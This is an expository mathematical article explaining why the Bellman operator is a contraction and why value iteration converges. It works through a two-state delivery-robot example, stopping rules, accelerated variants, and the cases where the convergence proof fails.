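# The contraction of the Bellman operator and what it does and does not show about optimal policies

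## What are a Markov decision process, a value function and an optimal policy?

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. In each situation, an agent acts, receives a reward and moves to a new situation that depends partly on its action and partly on chance. Engineers, economists and AI researchers use such models to work out how a robot, a factory or a piece of software should act when today's choice changes tomorrow's options. A standard way to solve one is to guess how much each situation is worth, then repeatedly correct the guesses with the Bellman operator, a formula named after the American mathematician Richard Bellman. Under fairly mild conditions, each correction shrinks the largest error by at least a fixed proportion, so the guesses converge to the same answer wherever they started. Mathematicians call a map with this shrinking property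 a contraction. This convergence is proven, but how useful the answer is to someone who has to act on it is a separate question.

### The parts of the model

Blackwell (1962), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, set out the model in almost the form textbooks use today. A system is always in one of finitely many states. Periodically, say once a day, someone observes the state and chooses an action from a finite set. The state and action determine an immediate income and the probability of each possible next state. A unit of income that arrives n days from now counts as βⁿ units today, where 0 ≤ β < 1. The task is to choose the policy with the highest total expected income.

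Current notation differs mainly in its letters. A state is s, an action is a, and the reward is r(s, a). The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The discount factor is now usually γ (gamma). With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 after one step and 0.81 after two. A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of the states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor.

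"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The modeller decides what counts as a state, so the state can include the relevant history, although this requires many more states. Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, considered a machine that produces items and sometimes breaks down, with odds that depend on its age. A single state "running" would omit this information, so Bellman used a list of counts as the state, giving the number of items produced since each possible source of trouble was last examined.

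A policy, written π, is a rule that says which action to take in each state, or with what probabilities to take each action. The value function of a policy gives the expected discounted sum of rewards from each starting state:

V^π(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, starting in s and following π.

V*(s) is the best such value that any policy can reach from s. A policy is optimal if it reaches V*(s) from every state at once. (It is not obvious that one policy can manage this everywhere, but in a finite model with γ below one some policy always does.) A companion quantity attaches a value to actions as well as states:

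Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. This is the worth of taking action a now and acting optimally from then on.

### A courier with two speeds

A small example illustrates all of these definitions. A delivery robot is either working or broken. When it is working, it can drive slowly or fast. When it is broken, the only action is repair, which takes one step. The discount factor is 0.9.

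| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| working | slow | 1 | working |
| working | fast | 2 | working or broken, probability 0.5 each |
| broken | repair | 0 | working |

Under the policy "always slow", the robot collects 1 at every step forever, which is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …. After one step the robot is back in the state it started from, so the policy's value V there satisfies V = 1 + 0.9V, which gives V = 10. A broken robot needs one step of repair before it can start, so from "broken" the same policy is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

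For "always fast", write W for the value of working and B for the value of being broken. Then

W = 2 + 0.9 × (0.5W + 0.5B) and B = 0.9W.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives W = 2 + 0.45W + 0.405W = 2 + 0.855W. So W = 2/0.145 = 13.79, and B = 12.41.

Driving fast has the higher value from both states, even though the robot then spends a third of its time under repair in the long run. It earns 2 per step the rest of the time, so it averages 4/3 per step, compared with 1 for the slow robot. Mixing the two speeds is worse than always driving fast. If the robot drives fast with probability p whenever it works, the same algebra gives a value of (1 + p)/(0.1 + 0.045p) from "working". This value rises steadily with p, from 10 at p = 0 to 12.24 at p = 0.5 and 13.79 at p = 1.

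From "working", driving slowly for one step and fast ever after is worth 1 + 0.9 × 13.79 = 13.41, slightly less than the 13.79 from always driving fast. No one-step departure from this policy increases the value, so fast is the optimal action. Therefore Q*(working, slow) = 13.41 and Q*(working, fast) = 13.79, and V* is 13.79 from "working" and 12.41 from "broken".

### From equations to operators

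Each of those calculations used the same trick: the worth of a state equals the reward now plus 0.9 times the expected worth of the next state. To get an operator, apply the right-hand side of that equation to any guess V whatever, meaning any assignment of one number to each state. For a fixed policy π that picks one action π(s) in each state, the Bellman operator is

(T^π V)(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′).

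(For a policy that randomises, average the right-hand side over its actions.) The second operator, T without a superscript, takes the best action in each state:

(T V)(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

Both operators turn one list of numbers into another. A fixed point of an operator is a list that the operator leaves unchanged. V^π is a fixed point of T^π, and V* is a fixed point of T. The equation V* = T V* is called Bellman's equation. In the *Introduction* to his monograph on abstract dynamic programming, Bertsekas writes the same two operators for costs, so he takes a minimum where the formulas above take a maximum. The two formulations are equivalent.

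Given any guess V, the greedy policy takes in each state the action that attains the maximum in T V. Suppose V is the value of the always-slow policy, which is 10 for "working" and 9 for "broken". Under that guess, slow is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and fast is worth 2 + 0.45 × (10 + 9) = 10.55, so the greedy policy switches to fast. A bad guess can lead to a worse policy. If V is 30 for "working" and 0 for "broken", slow is worth 28 and fast 15.5, so the greedy policy chooses slow. Bertsekas states that in discounted models of this kind, a policy that depends only on the current state is optimal exactly when it is greedy under V*, meaning that T^π V* = T V*.

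To speak of errors shrinking, one needs a measure of how far apart two value functions are. The usual choice is the sup norm, the largest absolute value over all states:

‖V‖ = max over s of |V(s)|.

The always-slow values (10 and 9) differ from the optimal ones (13.79 and 12.41) by 3.79 in one state and 3.41 in the other, so the distance between them is 3.79. Because the norm is the largest difference in any state, a bound on it holds for every state. With infinitely many states, the differences may have no maximum, so the norm uses their supremum (least upper bound) instead.

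Value iteration is then very short:

1. Choose any starting guess V₀, for instance zero everywhere.
2. Compute V₁ = T V₀, then V₂ = T V₁, and so on, updating every state in each round.
3. Stop when ‖Vₖ₊₁ − Vₖ‖ falls below a chosen tolerance.
4. Return the greedy policy under the last value function.

For the courier, starting from zero, the first five rounds come out as follows.

| Round | Slow from working | Fast from working | New V(working) | New V(broken) |
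|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 2.80 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 3.61 | 4.12 | 4.12 | 2.61 |
| 4 | 4.70 | 5.03 | 5.03 | 3.70 |
| 5 | 5.52 | 5.93 | 5.93 | 4.52 |

When the values start at zero, the numbers in round k are the best expected discounted totals that the robot can collect in k steps. After five rounds the value of "working" is still less than half of 13.79. But the greedy action has been the right one since round 1, although its margin in round 2 was only 0.1.

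### Where the ideas came from

The contraction argument first appeared in game theory. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, studied two opponents who move through a set of states. In each state both choose an action at the same time, one pays the other, and chance picks the next state. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call this the first general dynamic model of a game. As Vrieze (1987) describes it in *Stochastic games with finite state and action spaces*, the game stops with positive probability in every state and for every pair of actions. Shapley's model has this stopping probability instead of a discount factor.

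That chance of stopping has the same effect as discounting. *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) retraces the argument. Let s be the smallest stopping probability and M the largest payoff in absolute size. Play lasts beyond t steps with probability at most (1 − s)ᵗ, so the expected total cannot exceed M + (1 − s)M + (1 − s)²M + … = M/s. The map that updates the values of the states multiplies the largest gap between two guesses by at most 1 − s. In the courier's case, γ = 0.9 gives the same expected totals as a delivery contract that ends with probability 0.1 after each step and pays undiscounted rewards until then. No policy can therefore be worth more than 2/0.1 = 20. If one of Shapley's players has no choices to make, the game becomes an MDP.

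Dreyfus dates Bellman's interest in multistage decision problems to the summer of 1949, when Bellman was a consultant at the RAND Corporation in Santa Monica. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) objected to listing every possible sequence of decisions and comparing the totals. Twenty choices between slow and fast make more than a million sequences. He pointed out that it is enough to have a rule that gives the decision for the current state. The equation for finding such a rule comes from his principle of optimality, which is that whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be optimal for the state it led to.

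One of Bellman's examples was a gold-mining machine that its owner can use in either of two mines, each time risking damage beyond repair. The solution is to choose the mine with the higher ratio of immediate expected gain to immediate expected loss. Bellman added that a counterexample by Karlin and Shapiro showed that this rule can fail in more complicated processes, which is a good reason to compute values that account for later stages. He also noted that more than one policy may achieve the unique optimal value, and he expected successive approximation to converge geometrically in most applications.

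Blackwell credited Ronald Howard's book with solving the discounted problem, and treated the "substantially more difficult" case β = 1 as a limit of the discounted one. Three years later he gave two conditions that make an operator a contraction; Wikipedia's *Blackwell's contraction mapping theorem* traces them to his 1965 paper. The first is monotonicity: raising the guess never lowers the result. The second is discounting: adding a constant c ≥ 0 to every value raises the result by at most γc. The courier's operator satisfies both conditions. In the case of discounting, adding 10 to both values raises every entry of T V by exactly 9.

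In 1967, Eric Denardo made contraction the organising idea. He dropped the details of particular problems and kept a few shared properties, chiefly contraction and monotonicity. Contraction alone implies, by a fixed-point argument, that the functional equation has a unique solution. If monotonicity also holds, that solution is the optimal value function. Bertsekas builds on this approach and classifies problems across the whole field by whether the two properties hold. A recent text from QuantEcon, a project that publishes material on computational economics, replaces contraction with order-theoretic assumptions, on the grounds that the operators for fixed policies almost always preserve order, even when they are not contractions.

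### The model and the world

Bellman defined an optimal policy as the one "most advantageous according to some preassigned criterion", so someone has to choose the criterion first. He called the endless sequence of decisions behind V* a "fictitious" process, useful for mathematical purposes. QuantEcon's solution to a worker's two-period choice explicitly assumes that the worker cares about expected values and knows how to compute them.

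The same is true of the courier's table. We call the MDP as written down the "model" and the situation in which somebody uses the policy the "world". In the model, the robot breaks with probability 0.5 when it drives fast, but in the world the probability may be 0.8 on wet cobbles. Repair always takes one step in the model, but in the world the spare part may be out of stock. The rewards of 1 and 2 are the stated reward, which doesn't account for a pedestrian who has to jump out of the way. If the operator cares about pedestrians, the stated reward differs from the intended objective.

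"Always fast" is therefore a model-optimal policy, meaning it has the highest value in the model, regardless of how it performs in the world. The value of 13.79 is certain given the table, and it would be the same if the table didn't describe any real street. More rounds of value iteration cannot make the model more accurate, because T depends only on the transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor that somebody wrote down.

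## Why does value iteration converge when the discount factor is below one?

Take any two guesses V and V′ at the values of the states, and apply the Bellman operator T to both. When γ is below one, the two results are closer together than the two guesses were:

‖T V − T V′‖ ≤ γ ‖V − V′‖.

If V′ is the optimal value function V*, which T leaves unchanged, the inequality implies that the largest error after one round of value iteration is at most γ times the largest error before it. From this bound we can derive that value iteration converges, how fast it does so, and when it is safe to stop.

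### What one round does to the largest error

In the lecture notes *Value Iteration*, Van Roy (2025) proves the inequality in five lines. The proof has three steps, one each for the maximising, averaging and discounting in T.

Maximising comes first. Let f and g be two lists of numbers with one entry per action. Then

|max f − max g| ≤ max |f − g|.

To see this, let a be the action at which f is largest. Since max g is at least g(a), max f − max g is at most f(a) − g(a), which is at most the largest gap between corresponding entries of the lists. Swapping f and g gives the same bound on max g − max f. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives the example of the lists (3, 5) and (4.5, 4), whose entries differ by 1.5 and 1 but whose maxima differ by only 0.5.

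For the averaging step, fix a state s and an action a. The reward r(s, a) appears in both T V and T V′, so it cancels in the difference, which leaves

γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [V(s′) − V′(s′)].

The probabilities are non-negative and add up to one, so the sum is a weighted average of the differences between the two guesses. Its absolute value is therefore at most the largest absolute difference, ‖V − V′‖. The third step is to multiply this bound by the γ in front of the sum. Together, the steps give |(T V)(s) − (T V′)(s)| ≤ γ‖V − V′‖ for every state s, including the one where the left side is largest.

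The courier's two earlier guesses, (30, 0) and (10, 9) with "working" listed first, illustrate the inequality even though they lead to different choices of speed. The guesses are 20 apart. T turns the first into (28, 27) and the second into (10.55, 9), which differ by 17.45 and 18, so the distance falls to 18, exactly 0.9 × 20.

When two guesses differ by the same constant in every state, an update multiplies the distance between them by exactly γ, so no smaller factor works for every pair of guesses.

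### Blackwell's route

Blackwell's two conditions, monotonicity and the discounting of added constants, lead to the same inequality without any calculation inside the formula for T. Rauch and Toda (2023), in *Visualizing the Contraction Mapping Theorem*, give the short proof. Let d be the distance between V and V′, so that V ≤ V′ + d in every state. By monotonicity and then discounting,

T V ≤ T(V′ + d) ≤ T V′ + γd.

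So T V exceeds T V′ by at most γd in any state. Swapping V and V′ gives the same bound in the other direction, so the distance between T V and T V′ is at most γd.

This route is convenient when the states cannot be listed. Rauch and Toda apply it to Robinson Crusoe, who decides each season how many potatoes to eat and how many to plant. The state is his stock of potatoes, which can be any non-negative number. Raising the guessed value of next season's stock cannot lower the best total he can reach, and adding a constant to that guess adds exactly γ times the constant to that total. If his utility is bounded and continuous and the harvest depends continuously on the planting, T is a contraction.

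The two conditions are sufficient for a contraction but not necessary. For example, the map that sends a number x to −x/2 is a contraction because it halves every distance, but it reverses the order of any two numbers.

### From shrinking distances to a single answer

In 1922 Stefan Banach proved that a contraction on a complete metric space has exactly one fixed point, and that applying the contraction repeatedly from any starting point converges to it. Value iteration converges because it repeatedly applies the Bellman operator, which is a contraction when the discount factor is below one.

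Start from any V₀ and set Vₖ₊₁ = T Vₖ. Each change is at most γ times the previous one, so ‖Vₖ₊₁ − Vₖ‖ ≤ γᵏ‖V₁ − V₀‖. The distance from round k to any later round m is at most the sum of the changes in between:

‖Vₘ − Vₖ‖ ≤ (γᵏ + γᵏ⁺¹ + …) ‖V₁ − V₀‖ = γᵏ/(1 − γ) × ‖V₁ − V₀‖.

The right-hand side goes to zero as k grows, so the guesses form a Cauchy sequence, meaning that the late guesses all lie close to one another.

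The iterates become arbitrarily close to one another, but they converge only if they have a limit in the space. The proof needs completeness only here, because in a complete space every Cauchy sequence has such a limit. Rawat gives an example of a contraction on an incomplete space. Halving is a contraction on the numbers above 0 and up to 1, but the halved numbers approach 0, which is outside the set, and the map has no fixed point. With finitely many states, a value function is a finite list of real numbers, and such lists form a complete space. With infinitely many states, the space of bounded functions is also complete under the sup norm.

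So the guesses have a limit; call it V̂. Since ‖T Vₖ − T V̂‖ ≤ γ‖Vₖ − V̂‖, the functions T Vₖ approach T V̂. But T Vₖ is just Vₖ₊₁, which approaches V̂, and therefore T V̂ = V̂. If U were another fixed point, then

‖V̂ − U‖ = ‖T V̂ − T U‖ ≤ γ‖V̂ − U‖,

and with γ below one this is possible only if the distance is zero. The limit is therefore the same whatever the starting guess. Rauch and Toda once started value iteration on a growth model like Crusoe's from an upside-down sine curve. The early rounds looked erratic, and the values still converged.

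Proving that V̂ is the best value any policy can reach requires monotonicity, the second of Denardo's two properties, as well as Banach's theorem. For any policy π, T^π V̂ ≤ T V̂ = V̂, because T takes the best action in each state and T^π may not. By monotonicity, applying T^π repeatedly to V̂ keeps the result at or below V̂, and because T^π is also a contraction, the result converges to V^π. Hence V^π ≤ V̂ for every policy. The greedy policy under V̂ satisfies T^π V̂ = V̂, and T^π has only one fixed point, so the value of this policy is V̂. Therefore V̂ = V*.

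We can use the same reasoning to learn something about V* before computing it. Suppose more potatoes never give Crusoe less utility or a smaller harvest. Then T turns any value function that never falls as the stock grows into another such function. If value iteration starts from one of these functions, every later iterate is also one, and so is the limit V*, because the set of these functions contains its limits. So a larger stock is never worth less under V*.

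*CertRL* (2020), a library for the proof assistant Coq, contains a machine-checked proof that value iteration converges. Coq accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and from results it has already checked. The library also covers the Bellman operator and the theorem that acting greedily on a policy's values gives a policy at least as good. *On the Reinhardt Conjecture and Formal Foundations of Optimal Control* (2022) explains that the developers shortened the work with a proof rule called contraction coinduction. This rule is the general form of the argument about Crusoe's stock.

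### Why the sup norm?

The averaging step depends on how one measures distance. Suppose a model has two states and a single action, which leads to state 1 from both. A guess that is 1 too high in state 1 and exact in state 2 has the error vector (1, 0). After one round, both errors are γ times the old error in state 1, so the vector is (γ, γ). Its largest entry has shrunk from 1 to γ, as the theorem requires, but its Euclidean length is √2 × γ. For γ = 0.9, that length has grown from 1 to about 1.27.

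If a hundred states all led to state 1, the Euclidean length of the error would grow from 1 to 9. An average cannot exceed its largest term, but the averages for many states can include the same large error, and the Euclidean norm counts it in each one.

This complicates the proof but does not stop the algorithm from converging. In the two-state example, the next round gives (γ², γ²), and from then on the Euclidean length also shrinks by a factor of γ each round. With finitely many states, an error that goes to zero in the sup norm goes to zero in every other norm too. The proof uses the sup norm because it guarantees that the error shrinks by at least a factor of γ in every round.

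### How fast, and when to stop

Applying the inequality k times gives

‖Vₖ − V*‖ ≤ γᵏ‖V₀ − V*‖.

For the courier, V* is (13.79, 12.41), so a start from zero has an error of 13.79.

| Round k | V(working) | V(broken) | Largest error | Bound, 0.9ᵏ × 13.79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.79 | 13.79 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 12.41 | 12.41 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 10.89 | 11.17 |
| 3 | 4.115 | 2.61 | 9.80 | 10.06 |
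| 4 | 5.03 | 3.70 | 8.77 | 9.05 |
| 5 | 5.93 | 4.52 | 7.89 | 8.14 |

The error falls a little faster than the bound in round 2. After round 1 the errors are 11.79 for "working" and 12.41 for "broken". Fast driving leads to each state half the time, so the next error for "working" is 0.9 times their average, which is less than 0.9 times the larger one. Rawat finds the same pattern in a model of a machine that wears out, and explains it by splitting the error into two parts. The part that is equal in both states is multiplied by exactly 0.9 each round. The other part is multiplied by 0.45 and soon disappears. For the courier, the first part starts at 13.33, so the bound is never more than about 4% too high, even in the long run. Value iteration therefore converges about as slowly here as the bound implies.

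The bound in the table contains V*, which nobody knows before solving the problem. The Cauchy estimate above avoids this. Let m go to infinity there, and it becomes

‖V* − Vₖ‖ ≤ γᵏ/(1 − γ) × ‖V₁ − V₀‖.

In the courier problem, the first round of value iteration changes the values by at most 2, so the error after k rounds is at most 20 × 0.9ᵏ. We therefore know after one round that 73 rounds will bring the error below 0.01.

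A sharper rule uses the most recent change. Treat Vₖ₋₁ as the starting guess and Vₖ as the result of the first round. The same estimate then gives

‖V* − Vₖ‖ ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × ‖Vₖ − Vₖ₋₁‖.

The error after each round is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the change in that round, so stopping when the change is at most ε(1 − γ)/γ guarantees an error of at most ε. With γ = 0.9, the multiplier γ/(1 − γ) is 9. The change in round 5 is 0.902, so the error is at most 8.12, and the true error is 7.89.

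Value iteration should stop only when the values change by less than the desired accuracy divided by the multiplier. For an accuracy of 0.01, the courier's threshold is 0.0011, which the values reach at round 69. It is easy to forget the multiplier and stop when the change falls below 0.01, which would end the calculation at round 48 with an error of 0.085. At γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 99, so the same mistake leaves a correspondingly larger error.

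### The price of a long horizon

The first bound guarantees an accuracy of 0.01 after 69 rounds at γ = 0.9, 946 at γ = 0.99, and about 11,800 at γ = 0.999. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 requires more rounds because each round removes only about 1% of the error instead of 10%, and because the initial error is larger, with V*(working) rising from 13.79 to 133.8. The slower shrinking alone would require 720 rounds from the initial error at γ = 0.9, and the larger initial error adds the other 226.

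Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give a simpler formula that is almost as tight. It takes at most

1/(1 − γ) × log(‖V₀ − V*‖/ε)

rounds to reach accuracy ε, where log is the natural logarithm. For the courier this comes to 73 and 951. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the "effective horizon", roughly the number of steps over which future rewards still count for much. As Chen and colleagues point out, the formula does not contain the number of states or actions. A model with a million states needs no more rounds than the courier does if its starting error, target accuracy and discount factor are the same. Each round takes far longer, of course, since it updates a million values.

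Rawat's simulations show the same growth in larger models. On random models with fifty states and a fixed policy, it took 81 rounds to bring the error below 0.001 at γ = 0.9, 1,075 at γ = 0.99 and 13,097 at γ = 0.999. (Someone who needs only the right action may be able to stop much sooner.)

### Faster variants

Gauss–Seidel value iteration speeds up convergence with little extra computation by using each new value as soon as it is available. In the courier's first sweep, "working" rises to 2, and "broken" then becomes 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 instead of 0. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by 0.855, so 47 sweeps are enough for an accuracy of 0.01. The gain can be much larger, as in one of Van Roy's examples, where a swimmer moves along a row of states towards a large reward at the far end. Gauss–Seidel converges there in a single sweep, while the standard method needs as many sweeps as there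 are states.

Van Roy also proves that value iteration converges whatever the order of updates, as long as every state keeps being updated. Whenever a state is updated, its new error is at most γ times the largest error at that moment. Once every state has been updated, the largest error is at most γ times what it was at the start.

Lee and Ryu (2023), in *Accelerating Value Iteration with Anchoring*, change the update itself. Their method mixes the starting guess back in at every round:

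Vₖ = βₖV₀ + (1 − βₖ) T Vₖ₋₁, with βₖ = 1/(1 + γ⁻² + γ⁻⁴ + … + γ⁻²ᵏ).

The starting guess serves as an anchor whose pull weakens over time. At γ = 0.9 its weight is 0.45 in the first round, 0.27 in the second and 0.18 in the third. Lee and Ryu measure progress by the Bellman error ‖T V − V‖, the amount by which one more application of T would change the values. Unlike the distance to V*, anyone can compute it. For ordinary value iteration, the guarantee after k rounds is (1 + γ)γᵏ times the initial distance to V*, which hardly falls when γ is close to one. For the anchored version, the corresponding factor is close to 2/(k + 1) when γ is near one. (When there is a choice of actions, the initial distance in this guarantee may also have to be measured to the values of the worst possible policy.)

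The example behind Lee and Ryu's lower bound shows where the anchored method's gain comes from. It is a chain of states with a single action. Each state leads to the one before it, except the first, which leads to itself. The second state gives a reward of 1, and the others give none. Along the chain, V* is 0, 1, γ, γ² and so on. Starting from zero, ordinary value iteration gets one more state right in each round and leaves the rest at zero, so after k rounds the Bellman error is γᵏ at one state and zero at the others. With γ = 0.99 and 102 states, that error is still 0.37 after 100 rounds, while Lee and Ryu's theorem guarantees at most 0.014 for the anchored method. They also prove that no method in a broad class can get below 0.0057 on this chain in the same number of rounds. In general, their guarantee is within a factor of four of the lower bound, provided that the first application of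 T moves no two values in opposite directions.

The class consists of methods that build each new guess from the starting guess and combinations of the changes T V − V seen so far. It excludes solving the equations directly, as with "always fast" in the courier example. Lee and Ryu leave open whether an iterative method outside the class could beat the bound.

The gain also applies only to the Bellman error. Lee and Ryu state that their guarantee for the distance to V* is worse than the ordinary one by a constant factor. Dividing a Bellman error by 1 − γ gives a bound on that distance, but on the chain this bound is 0.014 / (1 − γ) = 1.4, which is more than the starting distance of 1.

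A better worst case also doesn't mean a better result on every model. In the courier example, the values start at zero and have to rise, but the anchor pulls them back towards zero. After three rounds, the anchored method has a Bellman error of 1.18, against 1.09 for ordinary value iteration, and its values are 11.20 away from V* instead of 9.80. Lee and Ryu left testing the method's practical performance to future work. According to *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs* (2025), an earlier method by Goyal and Grand-Clément does reduce the value error faster for reversible MDPs, whose random movements look the same forwards and backwards in time. That method uses momentum, which carries part of the previous change into the next.

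Anchoring helps most clearly when γ = 1, where T may not be a contraction and ordinary value iteration may never converge. Lee and Ryu prove that the anchored Bellman error still falls at least as fast as 1/(k + 1) if a fixed point exists and the first application of T does not lower any value.

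## Which conditions does the proof need, and what happens when one fails?

The convergence proof needs a discount factor below one, bounded values, a best action in every state, and a single operator that describes every step. In a finite MDP with fixed rewards and probabilities, only the discount factor can cause a condition to fail. When a condition fails, value iteration may still converge even though the proof no longer applies, or the conclusion itself may be false.

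### A discount factor of one

At γ = 1 the inequality behind the proof becomes ‖T V − T V′‖ ≤ ‖V − V′‖, so applying T never moves two guesses further apart but does not necessarily bring them closer. If the only state has reward 0 and leads back to itself, then T V = V for every V, so every number is a fixed point and value iteration stays wherever it starts. Bellman's equation therefore does not determine the true total, which is 0.

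Suppose γ = 1 and two states, A and B, alternate. Leaving A earns 1 and leaving B earns −1. Starting from (0, 0), value iteration goes to (1, −1), then back to (0, 0), and repeats this cycle forever. The fixed points are (½, −½) and every pair obtained by adding the same constant to both numbers, but the iteration never reaches any of them. With γ below one, the values are 1/(1 + γ) and −1/(1 + γ), which approach ½ and −½ as γ approaches one.

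The original courier has no fixed point when γ = 1. Its value for "working" goes 2, 3, 4.5, 5.75, 7.125 and keeps growing, because the robot earns undiscounted rewards forever.

### Tasks that end

A task that is sure to end can do without discounting. Suppose the operator scraps the robot at its first breakdown, and it breaks with probability 0.1 when driving slowly and 0.5 when driving fast. With γ = 1,

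T V = max(1 + 0.9V, 2 + 0.5V).

This is a contraction with factor 0.9, and its fixed point is 10, the value of always driving slowly. The chance of ending takes the place of discounting, as it did in Shapley's games.

Problems with γ = 1 and a cost-free final state are called stochastic shortest path problems. A policy is "proper" if it is certain to reach the final state. Even when every policy is proper, a single round may not shrink the largest error. For example, if a robot drives from street 2 to street 1 and then to the depot, an error of 1 in the value of street 1 becomes an error of 1 in the value of street 2 after one round, and disappears only after the next. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) reports that Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis proved that if all policies are proper, some fixed number of rounds together form a contraction. Banach's theorem therefore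 still applies, and convergence is still geometric.

Another repair is to use a weighted sup norm, which divides the error in each state by a positive weight w(s) before taking the largest. If street 1 has weight 1 and street 2 has weight 2, an error passing from street 1 to street 2 counts half as much, so each round is a contraction with factor ½. *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* (2022) uses such weights, with larger ones for states further from the goal.

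The harder case is when some policies never end. Suppose a stalled robot can be towed home for 10, or can wait at a cost of 1 per step, and waiting never fixes it. Since these are costs, the operator takes a minimum:

T J = min(10, 1 + J).

The guesses 0 and 1 become 1 and 2, so they stay equally far apart. Combining many rounds does not help, because two guesses far enough below 10 keep their distance for any given number of rounds. Yet 10 is the only fixed point, and value iteration reaches it from zero in ten rounds. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis proved that value iteration converges to a unique fixed point in every finite model in which some policy is proper and every improper policy has infinite cost from at least one state. The contraction proof can fail in such models, as it does here, and then a geometric rate is no longer guaranteed from every starting guess.

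The conclusion also fails if waiting has zero cost. The operator becomes min(10, J), and every number up to 10 is a fixed point. These include 0, the cost of waiting forever, and 10, the lowest cost of any policy that brings the robot home. Bertsekas (2017), in *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, finds a similar pair of solutions in problems with infinitely many states and non-negative costs. Within a suitable class of functions, the best cost over all policies is the smallest solution of Bellman's equation, and the best cost over proper policies is the largest. Value iteration may converge to either, depending on its starting guess. Bellman's equation does not determine whether leaving the robot in the street is acceptable, so whoever sets up the problem has to decide.

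### Tasks that never end

For a task that goes on forever without discounting, one can maximise the average reward per step instead of the total. (Whether that is a better objective is a separate question.) The courier's values at γ = 1 grow by 2, 1, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.375 in the first five rounds, and these increases approach 4/3, the average reward of always driving fast. If the best average g is the same from every state, Bellman's equation becomes

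T h = h + g,

where h records how much better or worse it is to start in one state than in another. For the courier, g = 4/3 and h = (⅔, −⅔), and adding a constant to h gives another solution. Subtracting the new value of one chosen state after every round stops the numbers from growing.

A classical result shows that the estimate (Vₖ − V₀)/k is within 2‖V₀ − h‖/k of the average reward. But a good estimate of the average does not guarantee a good policy. The average-reward Bellman error ‖T V − V − g‖ is a more useful measure. When the best average is the same from every state, the greedy policy's average reward falls short of it by at most this error. Under ordinary value iteration, the error goes to zero if the optimal policies are aperiodic, meaning they do not lock the system into a cycle of fixed length. The alternating states A and B are locked into such a cycle, and their Bellman error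 stays at 1.

The cycle disappears if each new guess is the mean of the old guess and its update. The alternating states then go from (0, 0) to (½, −½) in one round and stay there. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Rates of Value Iteration for Average-Reward MDPs*, prove that the Bellman error of this averaged method is at most about 2.26‖V₀ − h‖/√k when the best average is the same from every state. For the anchored method, with weight 2/(k + 2) on the starting guess, they prove a better bound of 8‖V₀ − h‖/(k + 1). Despite its weaker bound, the averaged method is faster on the alternating states, where the anchored method's errors are 1/3, 1/3, 1/5, 1/5, 1/7, 1/7 and so on.

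Lee and Ryu also show that no method in a broad class, which includes all of these, can guarantee an error below ‖V₀ − h‖/(k + 1). The anchored method's guarantee is therefore within a factor of eight of the best possible in that class. This rate is much slower than geometric convergence. If ‖V₀ − h‖ = 1, the anchored bound guarantees an error of 0.01 after 799 rounds and 0.001 after 7,999. With a discount factor of 0.9, reducing the guaranteed error from 0.01 to 0.001 would take only 22 more rounds.

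The guarantee weakens when the best average depends on where the system ends up. Suppose the courier earns 1 on the first step and chooses between two districts it can never leave, one paying 1 per step and the other 0.99. The general bound in Lee and Ryu then applies only after 600 rounds when starting from zero, because the number of rounds needed is inversely proportional to the gap of 0.01. *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs* replaces this dependence on the gap with dependence on the longest expected time any policy spends on actions that lower the best attainable average. In this example that time is one step, since the courier can make the wrong choice only once.

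Another route is to solve the discounted problem with γ very close to one. In a finite model, a policy that is optimal for all γ close enough to one also has the best average reward. With infinitely many states, this can fail even when rewards are bounded and each state has finitely many actions. *Averaging vs. Discounting in Dynamic Programming* (Flynn, 1974) gives a counterexample.

### Values that stay bounded

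With infinitely many states, a discount factor γ below one does not guarantee that Bellman's equation has only one solution. Let the states be 0, 1, 2 and so on, let state n lead to n + 1, and let every reward be zero. The true value is zero everywhere. But for any constant c, the function V(n) = cγ⁻ⁿ also satisfies Bellman's equation, since γ × cγ⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ = cγ⁻ⁿ. When c is positive, each state's value comes entirely from the higher value assigned to the next state, although no reward ever arrives. Value iteration started from V leaves it unchanged. The only bounded solution is the one with c = 0, so the theorem's uniqueness claim has to be restricted to some class of functions, such as the bounded functions.

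Unbounded rewards cause a different problem. If state n pays 2ⁿ and γ = 0.9, the total from state 0 is 1 + 1.8 + 1.8² + …, which is infinite, and no choice of norm can help. If state n pays n, the total is finite. It is

V(n) = 10n + 90,

but this function is unbounded, so its distance from a starting guess of zero is infinite and remains infinite after every round.

A weighted sup norm repairs the second case. With the weight w(n) = n + 10, a round of value iteration multiplies the largest weighted error by at most

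0.9 × (n + 11)/(n + 10) ≤ 0.99.

The lecture notes *Infinite Horizon Discounted Cost Problems* (2009) point out that the functions with finite weighted norm form a complete space, so Banach's theorem applies. The weight has to be chosen with care because w(n) = n + 1 would give a factor of 1.8 at state 0, and a contraction needs a factor below 1.

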